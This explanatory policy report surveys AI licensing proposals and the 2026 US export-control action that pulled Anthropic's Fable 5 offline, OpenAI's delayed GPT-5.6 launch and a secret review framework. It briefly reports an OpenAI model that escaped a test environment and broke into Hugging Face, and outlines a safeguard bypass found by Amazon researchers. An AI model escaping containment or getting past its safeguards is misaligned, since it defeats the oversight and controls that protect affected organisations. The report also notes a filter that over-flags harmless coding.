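Suppose one requirement is that the public can't use the model to break into a well-defended hospital network, and Alder 4 breaks into one during the tests. Alder can train the ability out of the model, but it would then have to repeat a large sample of the tests the model had already passed. Or it can change its release plans, for example by filtering the public version and giving only vetted security firms the unfiltered one. Salvador expects that companies may prefer to change the release. An agency that set out to judge a model may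 therefore end up approving restrictions on its use.

The board accepts Alder's new plan and issues a deployment card, which sets the conditions under which Alder may release the model. Any other release is illegal. The card might require the public version to block requests to write exploits, security firms to show written permission from a system's owner, and Alder to keep records for inspectors. When someone asks Alder 4 to find flaws in hospital software, Alder's filters and staff still handle the request, but they apply a rule the agency has approved, and Alder can't loosen it to win customers from a competitor.

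### After the licence is granted

Alder must keep testing the model after release, because new tools can make an old model more capable. It also reports harmful incidents and near misses, and inspectors visit to check that it is following the card. If Alder trains the model further to fix a weakness, it tells the agency, which may repeat some tests while customers keep using the model. If Alder wants to let individual researchers, and not just security firms, use the model to write exploits, it needs an amended card.

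The agency can order Alder to withdraw a dangerous model, much as the FAA grounded Boeing's 737-9 MAX aircraft in early 2024. This is practical only while Alder hosts the model itself. Even then, a sudden shutdown could cause harm if hospitals relied on Alder 4. The AI Kill Switch Act would also have officials consider milder measures, such as slowing the system down, disabling one of its capabilities or moving users to an earlier version.

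Salvador also worries that Alder could report false results, or use an unapproved model inside the company, where no customer would notice. Inspections and whistleblower protection would help, but Salvador thinks earlier research has not solved the problem of enforcement.

### What drug and aircraft regulators can measure in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) got its power over new drugs after a liquid medicine killed more than 100 people in 1937. The company that sold it had checked its flavour, appearance and fragrance but not its toxicity. A 1938 law made companies submit evidence of safety before they sold a new drug, and gave the FDA 60 days to object. In 1962 Congress extended this period to 180 days and required clinical trials of both safety and effectiveness.

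A clinical trial tests something narrow, such as whether a particular dose helps people with a particular disease do better than similar people who don't take it. The FDA then approves the drug for that use. American doctors may still prescribe it for other conditions, known as off-label use, but the company generally may not promote it for them. So drug approval restricts what the company can claim and sell, but leaves much of the decision about use to a trained professional who can examine the patient.

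People usually use a general-purpose model directly, without a professional approving each use as a doctor does when prescribing a drug. Alder could not list all the uses of its model in advance, let alone run a trial for each. For the riskiest tasks, an agency could give professionals a similar role by accrediting security firms to judge when to write an exploit, and removing the accreditation of firms that judged badly. It would be absurd to require a professional's approval for everything people ask of a model, such as help with a spreadsheet.

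Aircraft rules are more exact than drug trials. Salvador quotes one that requires a two-engine aircraft to be able to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2 per cent from 400 feet above the take-off surface. FAA pilots can fly the aircraft and measure this, and engineers can use physics to calculate its performance at other weights and temperatures. Engineers have no comparable theory for AI models. Developers can estimate how a model's general performance will improve with more computation, but they are much worse at predicting which new abilities it will gain. Unlike aircraft passengers, some users of AI models also spend weeks trying to make them fail, by searching for a jailbreak that gets past their safeguards.

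Some parts of aircraft certification don't depend on knowing every use in advance. The FAA adds special conditions when a design has a feature that its ordinary rules don't cover, and the Airbus A380 had 32 of them. An AI agency could likewise add a requirement if it found, while a model was being trained, that the model would be able to operate a web browser by itself. It could also approve a project in stages, inspect the company's sites and collect incident reports from every developer in one place.

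Salvador cites the FAA's safety record, with only two deaths in American commercial aviation between 2010 and 2024, as a reason to copy the agency. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided over Washington, killing 67 people, but a failure in certifying aircraft design did not cause the collision. The crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners in Indonesia and Ethiopia, which killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, are more relevant. The FAA had let Boeing employees do much of the certification work, and its officials did not fully understand the flight-control software that contributed to both crashes. An AI agency that lacked experts would be tempted to delegate in the same way.

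The licensing agency would also have much less time to make each decision. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and had upgraded it twice by November. An agency that took 180 days over each decision would still have been considering the first version.

### China's registration system

China already has a permission system for generative AI. Under rules that took effect in August 2023, a company offering the public a service that could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The rules call this a filing, but in practice companies wait for the regulator to accept it before they launch, so it works much like a licence.

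The official guidance of February 2024 set the test, and a national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025. The guidance lists 31 risks in five groups: violations of "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial wrongdoing such as revealing trade secrets, violations of other people's rights, and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine. A company must write at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 per cent of the answers in a sample of at least 1,000 must be acceptable. The service must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a list of questions it should refuse, and at most 5 per cent of a list it should answer.

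American developers face no such limit on refusing innocent requests, and a regulator elsewhere could usefully copy the limit. The Chinese figures would need more care, because the company writes the questions itself and may tune its model to them. Chinese officials also question the models before accepting a filing.

The regulator had registered 346 services by the end of March 2025, up from 302 three months earlier. This shows that a government can process hundreds of applications if it has a short test to apply. But this test mostly covers what a model's answers say, which an official can judge by reading them. To find out whether a model could break into a hospital's network, an official would have to give it tools, a realistic target and many attempts. The system also leaves out models that companies develop and use only internally, so it would miss dangers that arise before release.

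Companies go through the same procedure for both discrimination and political censorship. If the law lets officials add to the list of risks, a licensing agency set up to prevent cyberattacks could acquire political duties.

### The American bills of 2025 and 2026

No bill introduced in Congress in these two years has gone as far as Salvador's plan. Hawley and Blumenthal came closest in September 2025 with the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which would have the Department of Energy test models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer that refused to take part, or withheld its code, data or weights when the department asked for them, could not deploy its model and would be fined at least $1 million a day if it did.

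But the bill sets no pass mark, so Alder would get a report on its model's dangers and could then release the model however badly it had done. Within 360 days of the bill becoming law, the department would have to send Congress recommendations that included licensing requirements based on its test results. This order makes some sense because officials would learn how to test models before they had to refuse anyone. However, the bill would give them no power to stop a release if an early test found something alarming.

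In July 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which would license the verifiers who check models rather than the models themselves. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending on AI development over three years would have to hire a licensed verifier. This resembles Ball's private regulators, except that the largest developers could not opt out. Verifiers would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh the risk of catastrophe that remains after the developer's efforts to reduce it. That judgment depends partly on values, so two competent verifiers could reach different conclusions about the same model.

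A verifier that found an imminent risk of catastrophe would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewal only if the Secretary made a new finding. No other federal official could restrict a model on these grounds, which would limit improvised measures like the export controls of June 2026. The bill would also stop states from imposing their own new duties related to catastrophic risk, such as audits and incident reports, but they could still regulate how people use AI.

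Salvador argues that any regulator able to force a recall is an approval regulator "in all but name", because companies will want to know its view before they release anything. This is probably too strong for the FRONTIER Act. The Secretary would have to show an imminent risk of catastrophe, defined by the same high threshold for deaths and damage as in California's SB 53, so a developer whose model might help someone break into one hospital would have little reason to consult the Secretary before release.

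Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on the same day. It would require large developers to be able to shut their systems down, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after a serious incident. The fine for disobeying could reach $20 million a day.

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) cites the OpenAI model that escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face as one reason for the bill. But the bill's definition of an incident excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", so OpenAI could argue that the law would not have applied. The government could reply that the exclusion requires a controlled environment, and that the test was no longer controlled once the model got out.

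| Proposal | Whom or what it covers | Before release | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salvador's plan | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | The agency approves the training and then the release | The agency inspects the developer and can order a recall |
| Risk Evaluation Act | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | The developer takes part in federal tests, which have no pass mark | The department recommends permanent rules to Congress |
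| FRONTIER Act | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties for large developers | The developer publishes a report on the model | The Secretary of Commerce can suspend or restrict the model in an emergency |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Systems that used more than $100 million of computation, from companies earning at least $500 million from them | The developer must be able to shut the system down | The Secretary of Homeland Security can order a shutdown after an incident |

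House committees approved 11 AI bills in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

### Established companies and freely available models

From 2013 to 2017, Wheeler chaired the Federal Communications Commission, which oversees more than three million licences to use radio frequencies. In his experience, licences enriched the companies that held them, and those companies used their political influence to weaken the conditions attached to them. For instance, broadcasters were once expected to promote a diversity of voices, but Wheeler writes that the industry gradually had such expectations weakened or removed. He fears that an AI licence would likewise become a "golden ticket" for a few large developers.

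Part of the comparison doesn't hold. Two stations can't use the same frequency in the same place, but an AI agency need not limit the number of licences, so Alder's licence would not stop a competitor from getting one. Newcomers would still have to pay for the application, and Salvador accepts that small firms may need subsidies. If complying cost $40 million, it would add about 10 per cent to the cost of Alder's $417 million training run. Most companies that could not afford such a run would fall below the threshold and pay nothing.

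Delay could hurt newcomers more than fees would. While the agency considers an application, an established developer can keep selling its previous model, but a new company may have nothing to sell. A firm deadline for decisions would help if the agency had enough staff to meet it.

Wheeler also thinks a licence for the largest models would miss much of the problem, since people can download smaller ones and adapt them. He compares this to pirate radio. His commission once shut down a station made up of a laptop and an ordinary transmitter hidden in a Brooklyn attic, and he expects "pirate AI" to be just as easy to set up.

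A licence could cover part of this gap. If Alder wanted to publish its weights, the agency could test the model with its safeguards removed and refuse permission if the result was too dangerous. The agency could do little about a model published by a foreign company or a small one below the threshold.

Wheeler would prefer a new agency that set standards for the effects of all AI products, whatever their size. His example is Tickle Me Elmo, a talking toy that had to meet his commission's limits on radio signals even though its maker needed no licence to broadcast. Such standards work well for a product that has the same effect wherever it is used, but they are harder to apply to a model that can help both a hospital and a hacker. A government could also combine his approach with a licence, setting basic standards for everyone and requiring prior approval only for the most capable models.

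### Enforcing a licence with chips

Alder could hardly hide its training run, which would occupy 100,000 chips for about 87 days. A government could go further and build the licence into the chips, so that each chip needs a fresh cryptographic key to keep running at full capacity. If every key covered 10¹⁹ operations, each of Alder's chips would need a new one about every seven hours. The agency could then stop an unauthorised run on the same day by withholding the keys.

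This would help with the training licence but not with limits on use. It would not control chips already in use without the mechanism, or chips whose owners managed to modify them. It would also create a new danger, because someone who stole or abused the power to issue keys could shut down data centres, along with any hospitals and banks that depended on them.

### Finding officials who understand the models

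Another obstacle, according to Gregory Smith, is the federal government's shortage of experts. He also sees no obvious agency to run the licensing. The Commerce Department has experience with AI testing and export controls on chips, while the Energy Department has national laboratories, supercomputers and long experience guarding nuclear secrets. Congress could also create a new agency, but it would have to hire nearly all its staff at once.

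Gregory Smith suggests using contractors at first while the government builds up its own technical staff, since an agency that depended on outsiders for long would struggle to question their advice. The agency would also need its own computing power for experiments.

The FRONTIER Act deals with the shortage by moving most of the work to private verifiers. To avoid a repeat of the FAA's experience with Boeing, the bill would require verifiers to show that they are independent of the AI industry. A verifier could lose its licence if models it had verified turned out too dangerous, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had failed to act. These rules are sensible, but they could leave few experts to hire.

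### Licences and freedom of speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech, and American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, in which the government stops speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. Requiring a licence to release a model could count as prior restraint. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, reach different conclusions about a model's algorithms, weights and outputs.

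They think the First Amendment likely protects the algorithms that engineers use to train and run a model, because people write, read and discuss them. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that he needed a government licence to publish Snuffle, an encryption program he had written as an academic project. A federal court agreed that his code was speech. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, which have since tended to ask how far a piece of software communicates ideas and how far it simply does a job.

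The weights probably have no such protection, since they instruct a machine and engineers do not discuss them one by one. Henderson and Lemley used a similar argument to doubt that developers have copyright in their weights. If both are right, the weights' functional nature makes it harder for a developer to enforce its own restrictions on a model and easier for the government to impose some.

Mark and Scher expect courts to protect a model's outputs as the speech of the person using it, much as they protect what someone writes with any other tool. They don't expect courts to treat the model itself as a speaker.

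A licence for releasing weights could still be challenged on free speech grounds, because officials would test a model by looking at its outputs. A court could decide that a rule against certain outputs regulates the content of speech. The government would then have to pass strict scrutiny by showing that the rule is narrowly written and serves a compelling interest. If the court saw the rule as neutral about content, the government would only have to show that the rule is substantially related to an important interest.

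Mark and Scher believe that a rule against helping people make biological weapons could survive even strict scrutiny. They cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on supporting terrorist groups, even when the support was training in peaceful ways to resolve conflicts. They are less confident about a rule meant to keep AI from escaping human control, because some judges could find that danger too speculative.

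Limits on lawful uses would be much harder to defend. If Alder's card banned help with political leaflets, the government would be restricting some of the speech the First Amendment protects most strongly. A licence has the best chance in court if it restricts only dangerous conduct, such as breaking into computers.

Unless a court finds the rule content-neutral, the licensing agency must have clear standards, decide promptly and let the applicant go to court, where the government must justify a refusal. Salvador's plan fits the last condition awkwardly because it relies on the developer to prove that its model is safe. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders fit better because the Secretary must justify them at a hearing and they expire. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company's request for reconsideration is automatically denied if the department does not answer within five days, but the company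 can still go to court.

The Supreme Court has never decided whether software or a model's outputs count as speech, so all of this could change. Mark and Scher are more confident that Congress would have to pass a new law. Under American courts' major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear permission from Congress before it claims a power of great economic or political importance, so it couldn't base an AI licensing system on an old statute that doesn't clearly authorize one.

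## How the US government came to control model releases in 2026

By the summer of 2026, Congress had not passed a law requiring a government licence for frontier models. But officials used a letter about exports to force Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 off the market, and OpenAI delayed the general release of GPT-5.6 at their request. Critics call this de facto licensing, meaning that developers wait for official approval even though no law requires it.

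### The order of 2 June

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, two months after Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to set up a way to review such models before release.

Their job included devising a classified process for benchmarking a model's cyber capabilities. The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model", after consulting other officials. The threshold concerns only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help people make biological weapons might not be covered.

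Officials also had to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. Under it, a developer could ask whether its unfinished model was covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose the trusted partners that would get it early. Another part of the order names rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among the organisations that might receive covered models to protect their systems.

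The 30 days come before the developer gives the model to trusted partners, according to Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, although press reports described them as a review before public release. The order sets no date for public release and no criteria for choosing the partners. An earlier draft allowed the government 90 days, but Trump rejected it because he feared it would stifle innovation, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026).

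One clause states that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". That clause limits only how officials may read that section. Another clause preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws, so the Commerce Department did not break the order when it claimed such a power ten days later. The order also creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a developer whose review took 60 days could not sue on the basis of the 30-day limit.

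The review was also voluntary. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for American legislators, warned that it could have gaps if major developers declined to take part.

### The letter of 12 June

Soon after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive passed the finding to officials, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026).

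At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to get a government licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, even inside the United States. The requirement applied to anyone who was neither an American citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, such as a French programmer working in Chicago on a temporary visa. It also covered some of Anthropic's own staff.

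The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they logged in. It could not comply by blocking foreign internet addresses, because an address shows roughly where someone is but not their nationality. Within hours the company had switched off both models for everyone.

The two sides disagreed about what Amazon had found. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, described the bypass as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon". Sacks said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls only after the company refused.

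Anthropic gave a very different account that evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. The bypass was essentially to ask the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. This is similar to the request about hospital software, and an honest security team might ask for the same thing every day.

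Anthropic later tested other models on the material in Amazon's report. Less capable ones, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. In one case Fable had also written code to show how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Anthropic said every model it tried could do that too, even Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much older model.

Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but CyberScoop also found that the private-sector reports behind the government's decision described capabilities that older commercial, open-source and Chinese models already had. This weakens the case for removing one company's model while leaving the others on sale. Officials could reply that a bypass that works on easy flaws might also work on difficult ones, but Anthropic said this technique had not unlocked any of the abilities that set Mythos apart.

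Neither side's account came from the testing process Trump had just ordered, because officials had not built it yet. The order gave the Commerce Department only a consultative role in that process. The department also made its decision on Fable without an interagency review. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs its export control bureau, told a House committee in July that none was required, as S&P Global (2026) reported.

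### What export law allows

The Commerce Department acted under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security normally publishes lists of what companies need permission to export. The bureau can also send a company an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a particular kind of transaction now needs a government licence. The letter takes effect immediately, without public consultation. The department has used these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

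The department had to treat access to a hosted model as an export because the model itself stays on American servers. Only users' requests and the model's answers cross the border, whereas a chip that an American company ships to China physically leaves the country.

It had two legal grounds, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One was a part of the 2018 Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation that lets the bureau require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

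The ban could reach people inside the United States through a rule on "deemed exports". If an engineer in California shows controlled technology to a Chinese colleague, the law may treat this as an export to China. But the rule applies only when someone "releases" technology or source code. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether letting someone use Fable counts as a release, because the user never sees the model's weights, design or source code. In 2016 the bureau explained that potential access to technology is not a release.

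Earlier official guidance also suggests that export controls do not cover remote access. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau took the view that using software over the internet is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export controls to remote access. Legislators probably would not have needed the bill if the department already had that power.

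The department could argue that a user can extract technology through a hosted service. Competitors can copy some of a model's abilities by training on its answers, which is called distillation. The Harvard Law Review compares this to reverse-engineering object code. The deemed-export rule doesn't cover object code, even though engineers can laboriously work backwards from it to something like the source.

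Rozenshtein suggests another argument, based on the model's answers. Export law defines technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so instructions for building a cyberweapon might qualify even if a model wrote them. This theory fits the danger better but covers much less. It would justify stopping Fable from giving a foreign user a working exploit, but not from helping the same user with a spreadsheet. To defend a total ban, the department would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably separate the two kinds of request.

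Controlling the weights would fit the law best, since the weights are the technology itself. But ordinary users never receive them, so controlling them would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign engineers, some of whom might be best able to repair the safeguards.

The letter also went much further than the military intelligence regulation seems to allow. That regulation covers a short list of countries, while the ban applied to every foreign national. Mayer Brown found no precedent for a ban this broad. A court would probably have had serious doubts about the letter, especially if it applied the major questions doctrine.

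### What a company could do about it

A company that receives such a letter can apply for the licence, ask the bureau to reconsider, or sue. The 2018 Act exempts export control decisions from the main statute for challenging federal agencies in court, so a company that sues would probably have to argue that the department had exceeded its legal powers or violated the Constitution.

Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada, had used Fable 5. On 23 June it sued, asking a federal judge in Washington to strike down the directive, The Next Web (2026) reported. It argued, among other things, that the government had exceeded its statutory authority. Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, so the suit left the legal question open.

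Any court challenge is difficult because a lawsuit over complicated regulations can take months, while the letter made a product unavailable worldwide in one evening. A developer in that position can gain more by satisfying the officials than by proving them wrong, and Anthropic chose to negotiate.

### How Mythos and Fable came back

On 26 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to Anthropic again. He had decided there were now enough safeguards for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. An annex listed the partners, and the exemption also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Anthropic described the partners as American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure.

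Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards, returned before Fable because the government could name its users, whereas anyone with an account could use Fable. Anthropic had previously chosen its partners after discussions with the government and others. Now an organisation's foreign staff could use Mythos only if the Commerce Department had listed the organisation.

Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored both models the next day. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the letter, which ended the licence requirement for both models. According to 9to5Mac, the letter recorded that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models, work with the government on procedures for future releases, and report malicious activity. Lutnick also said officials had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to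 evaluate and approve the models.

Anthropic promised to give officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, tell the government about serious bypasses, and provide computing power for government tests. It had also trained a new filter to block Amazon's technique. The filter flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding, so the government's intervention changed both when the public could use the model and what they could use it for.

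Anthropic said the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's testing centre, had examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that was true of the old ones, a narrow bypass seems a weaker reason for a worldwide shutdown.

The trouble arose partly because nobody had agreed how serious a bypass must be before a government should act. Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for scoring bypasses on four criteria: how far the bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little work an attack then requires, and how easily people can learn the technique. If Anthropic's tests were right, Amazon's technique would score low on the first criterion, because weaker models could do the same things. A shared scale would at least have shown exactly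 where the company and the officials disagreed.

### The delay to GPT-5.6

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June, the day Lutnick partly relaxed the controls on Mythos. It had planned to make the model generally available, but it explained in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it was starting with a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. The limit applied to all three versions, including Luna, the cheap and fast one.

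About 20 companies took part. OpenAI said it had "shared" their participation with the government, which could mean it only sent officials a list. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved the companies. OpenAI had expected it might have to release the model in stages, but not that officials would have to approve each customer.

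OpenAI judged that the strongest version, Sol, fell short of the "critical" level of cyber capability in its safety framework. Sol found bugs and some building blocks of an attack in the Chromium and Firefox browsers, but did not produce a complete working exploit by itself under the test conditions. OpenAI said it did not want this kind of government access process to become the long-term default, because the process kept the best tools from people who needed them, including cyberdefenders. It accepted the limit because it thought doing so was the best way to reach a broad release within weeks.

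On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a wide launch, and GPT-5.6 came out the next day. On 21 July, Google said it had also let the government use a model, 3.5 Flash Cyber, before release, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026).

In its account, OpenAI mentions a request, not a legal order, so in principle it could have refused. But it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. OpenAI lost 13 days of general sales to the delay, while Anthropic lost 19 days with Fable. Suppose a company expects the same losses, and refusing does it no harm unless the government responds with a ban. Complying then makes sense if the chance of a ban is above 13/19, or about 68 per cent. If each day of a ban costs twice as much as a day of delay, because customers have already built the model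 into their work, the threshold falls to about 34 per cent. A company that feared a longer ban might comply at much lower odds.

### The framework that nobody outside could read

The order set a deadline of 1 August for the voluntary framework. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that a White House official confirmed the deadline had been met. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August the White House went through the framework with a larger group of companies, including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, but did not plan to publish it, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The order didn't require publication, though it made only the cyber benchmark classified.

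Most of what the public knows about the framework comes from people who attended these meetings. According to their accounts in Axios' *Scoop* (4 August 2026), the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either. It leaves out open-weight models and does not restrict them after release. While the government has a model, it must keep the model in a high-security environment, limit which employees can use it and record who does. Several officials, rather than a single office, take part in the review.

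Leaving out open-weight models makes some sense, since nobody can recall a published file. But a review before release is most valuable for these models, because it would be the last chance to stop a dangerous one.

Even the companies involved had to rely on memory of the framework, because the White House did not let people at the August meeting scan or photograph it, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September. The companies still had questions about how to approach the government and who would review their models. One person summarised the definition of a covered model as the government telling companies "you know what I mean". The final copy had no process for public reports of incidents, such as the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models.

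By then OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the "critical" level. Because the framework was secret, outsiders could not check what standard, if any, officials had applied to Astra, or compare it with the one used to hold back GPT-5.6, a weaker model that had not reached that level.

The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered and whether it prevented companies from sharing them with foreign governments. The non-profit Protect Democracy Project had sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. But the White House's cyber office later declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

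### Whether the system is voluntary

Conner, who works on technology policy at the left-leaning think tank Center for American Progress, makes the case against the administration in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He argues that its steps together amount to a licensing regime, though no single step created one. Officials now influence what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. He thinks the action against Anthropic was an implicit threat to every other developer.

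Conner's greatest worry is favouritism. Under secret rules, officials could name one political party's national committee as a trusted partner shortly before an election and leave out the other's. They could also hold back one company's model while a competitor released its own. Both cases are hypothetical, but outsiders would struggle to detect either.

The dispute over Fable had already raised suspicions of this kind, because the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense, celebrated the export controls, but allies of the administration denied that the earlier feud played a part. OpenAI's delay two weeks later is some evidence that Anthropic was not the officials' only target.

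People with very different politics object to informal licensing. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, also called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime" in a comment to Semafor. He expected it to be more arbitrary and burdensome than what the Biden administration had done.

Large developers might mind the informal process less than their critics do. Just Security argues that it suits companies confident of their access to the White House, because they can help write the rules and gain official standing as trusted partners while smaller competitors struggle to learn what the rules are. Semafor reported that companies not included in the briefings might not volunteer for a review they knew so little about.

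The administration says the framework is voluntary, and the order's text supports this, since no clause punishes a developer for staying out. Officials lifted both restrictions within three weeks, and they excluded open-weight models. A formal licensing system like the one Salvador proposed would give an agency much more control, starting before a developer trained its model.

The administration also had reasons to act quickly. Jordan Rae Kelly, a cybersecurity official in Trump's first term, told CyberScoop that its position had merit. Older government procedures for deciding what to do about a software flaw could take weeks, she said, but people can now find flaws in seconds and exploit them in minutes. She did not think the administration had been clear, but said clarity was very hard to achieve in this field.

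The framework is voluntary on paper, but "voluntary" is a poor description of what happened in June. The government made it illegal for Anthropic to offer its models to foreigners until the company had satisfied the government, and Lutnick himself spoke of approval. The evidence of government control is less direct for GPT-5.6, since OpenAI agreed to the delay. But OpenAI planned an open launch, limited it at the government's request and waited for officials to clear a wider one, much as it would have under a licence.

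### What a formal licence would add

A company applying for a well-designed government licence would know what standard it had to meet, get a decision by a set date, learn the reasons for any refusal and be able to appeal. The table compares this with what the government did in 2026.

| Part of a formal licence | Controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Limited launch of GPT-5.6 | Voluntary framework |
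|---|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | None | None | None; the cyber benchmark is classified |
| Written reasons | A letter that cited national security and legal powers but gave no technical details | None in OpenAI's announcement | The order doesn't require any |
| Deadline for a decision | None; the controls lasted 18 days | None; the clearance came after 12 days | Up to 30 days of access, but no date for public release |
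| Appeal | Possible, but no court ruled on the letter | No formal order to appeal against | The order creates no enforceable rights |

The 30-day deadline is the only feature that comes close to what a formal licence would provide. It limits how long the government has access before trusted partners do, but not how long the public must wait. The Brennan Center asks what happens if the 30 days run out before officials finish their tests, or if they and the developer still disagree. In principle the developer could go ahead, but after June few would expect to do so without consequences.

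Some secrecy is justified, since a test loses its value once developers have the questions, and a list of the attacks that worry the NSA would be useful to attackers. But the government could keep the questions secret and still publish the threshold in general terms, the reasons for each restriction and the name of the official responsible. A hospital that had built Fable into its security work could then at least estimate the risk of losing access to it overnight.

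The informal approach has the one advantage that officials could drop the controls as soon as they were satisfied, without amending a regulation or a law, but they could reimpose the controls just as easily.

### Letting Congress write the rules

Several critics of the process accept that the government may sometimes need to stop a release. Conner thinks that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Anthropic, another critic, said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process written into law by Congress and based on technical facts.

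Rozenshtein found the legal basis for the June letter plausible, but he wants Congress to set meaningful standards if the government is going to control whether frontier models are available. War on the Rocks published a more detailed proposal, which separates testing a model from deciding what to do about the results. If Congress only set up a body of experts without legal powers, officials would still have to rely on tools such as export controls, and without good tests they might restrict the wrong model. Under the proposal, Congress would therefore create both an evaluator and a narrow emergency power, with written findings, strict time limits, restrictions proportionate to the danger, and court review.

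Under that proposal, the government would bear the burden of proof and could not keep a restriction in place without validated evidence. In June, by contrast, Anthropic had to persuade officials to lift a restriction. Among the bills before Congress, the FRONTIER Act comes closest to the proposal, with its temporary emergency orders.

Reddie points out that export controls were designed for things that cross borders, while officials are increasingly interested in who may use a model and for what. Only the company hosting the model can check that for each request. Even a law with clear criteria and a right of appeal would leave the developer to monitor its users and judge their intentions, despite its strong commercial reasons to keep them as customers.

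## When the government wants uses the developer forbids

A developer may turn away the government as a customer. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon then excluded the company as a risk to national security. Anthropic sued in two federal courts, winning in one and losing in the other.

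### From a contract dispute to a blacklist

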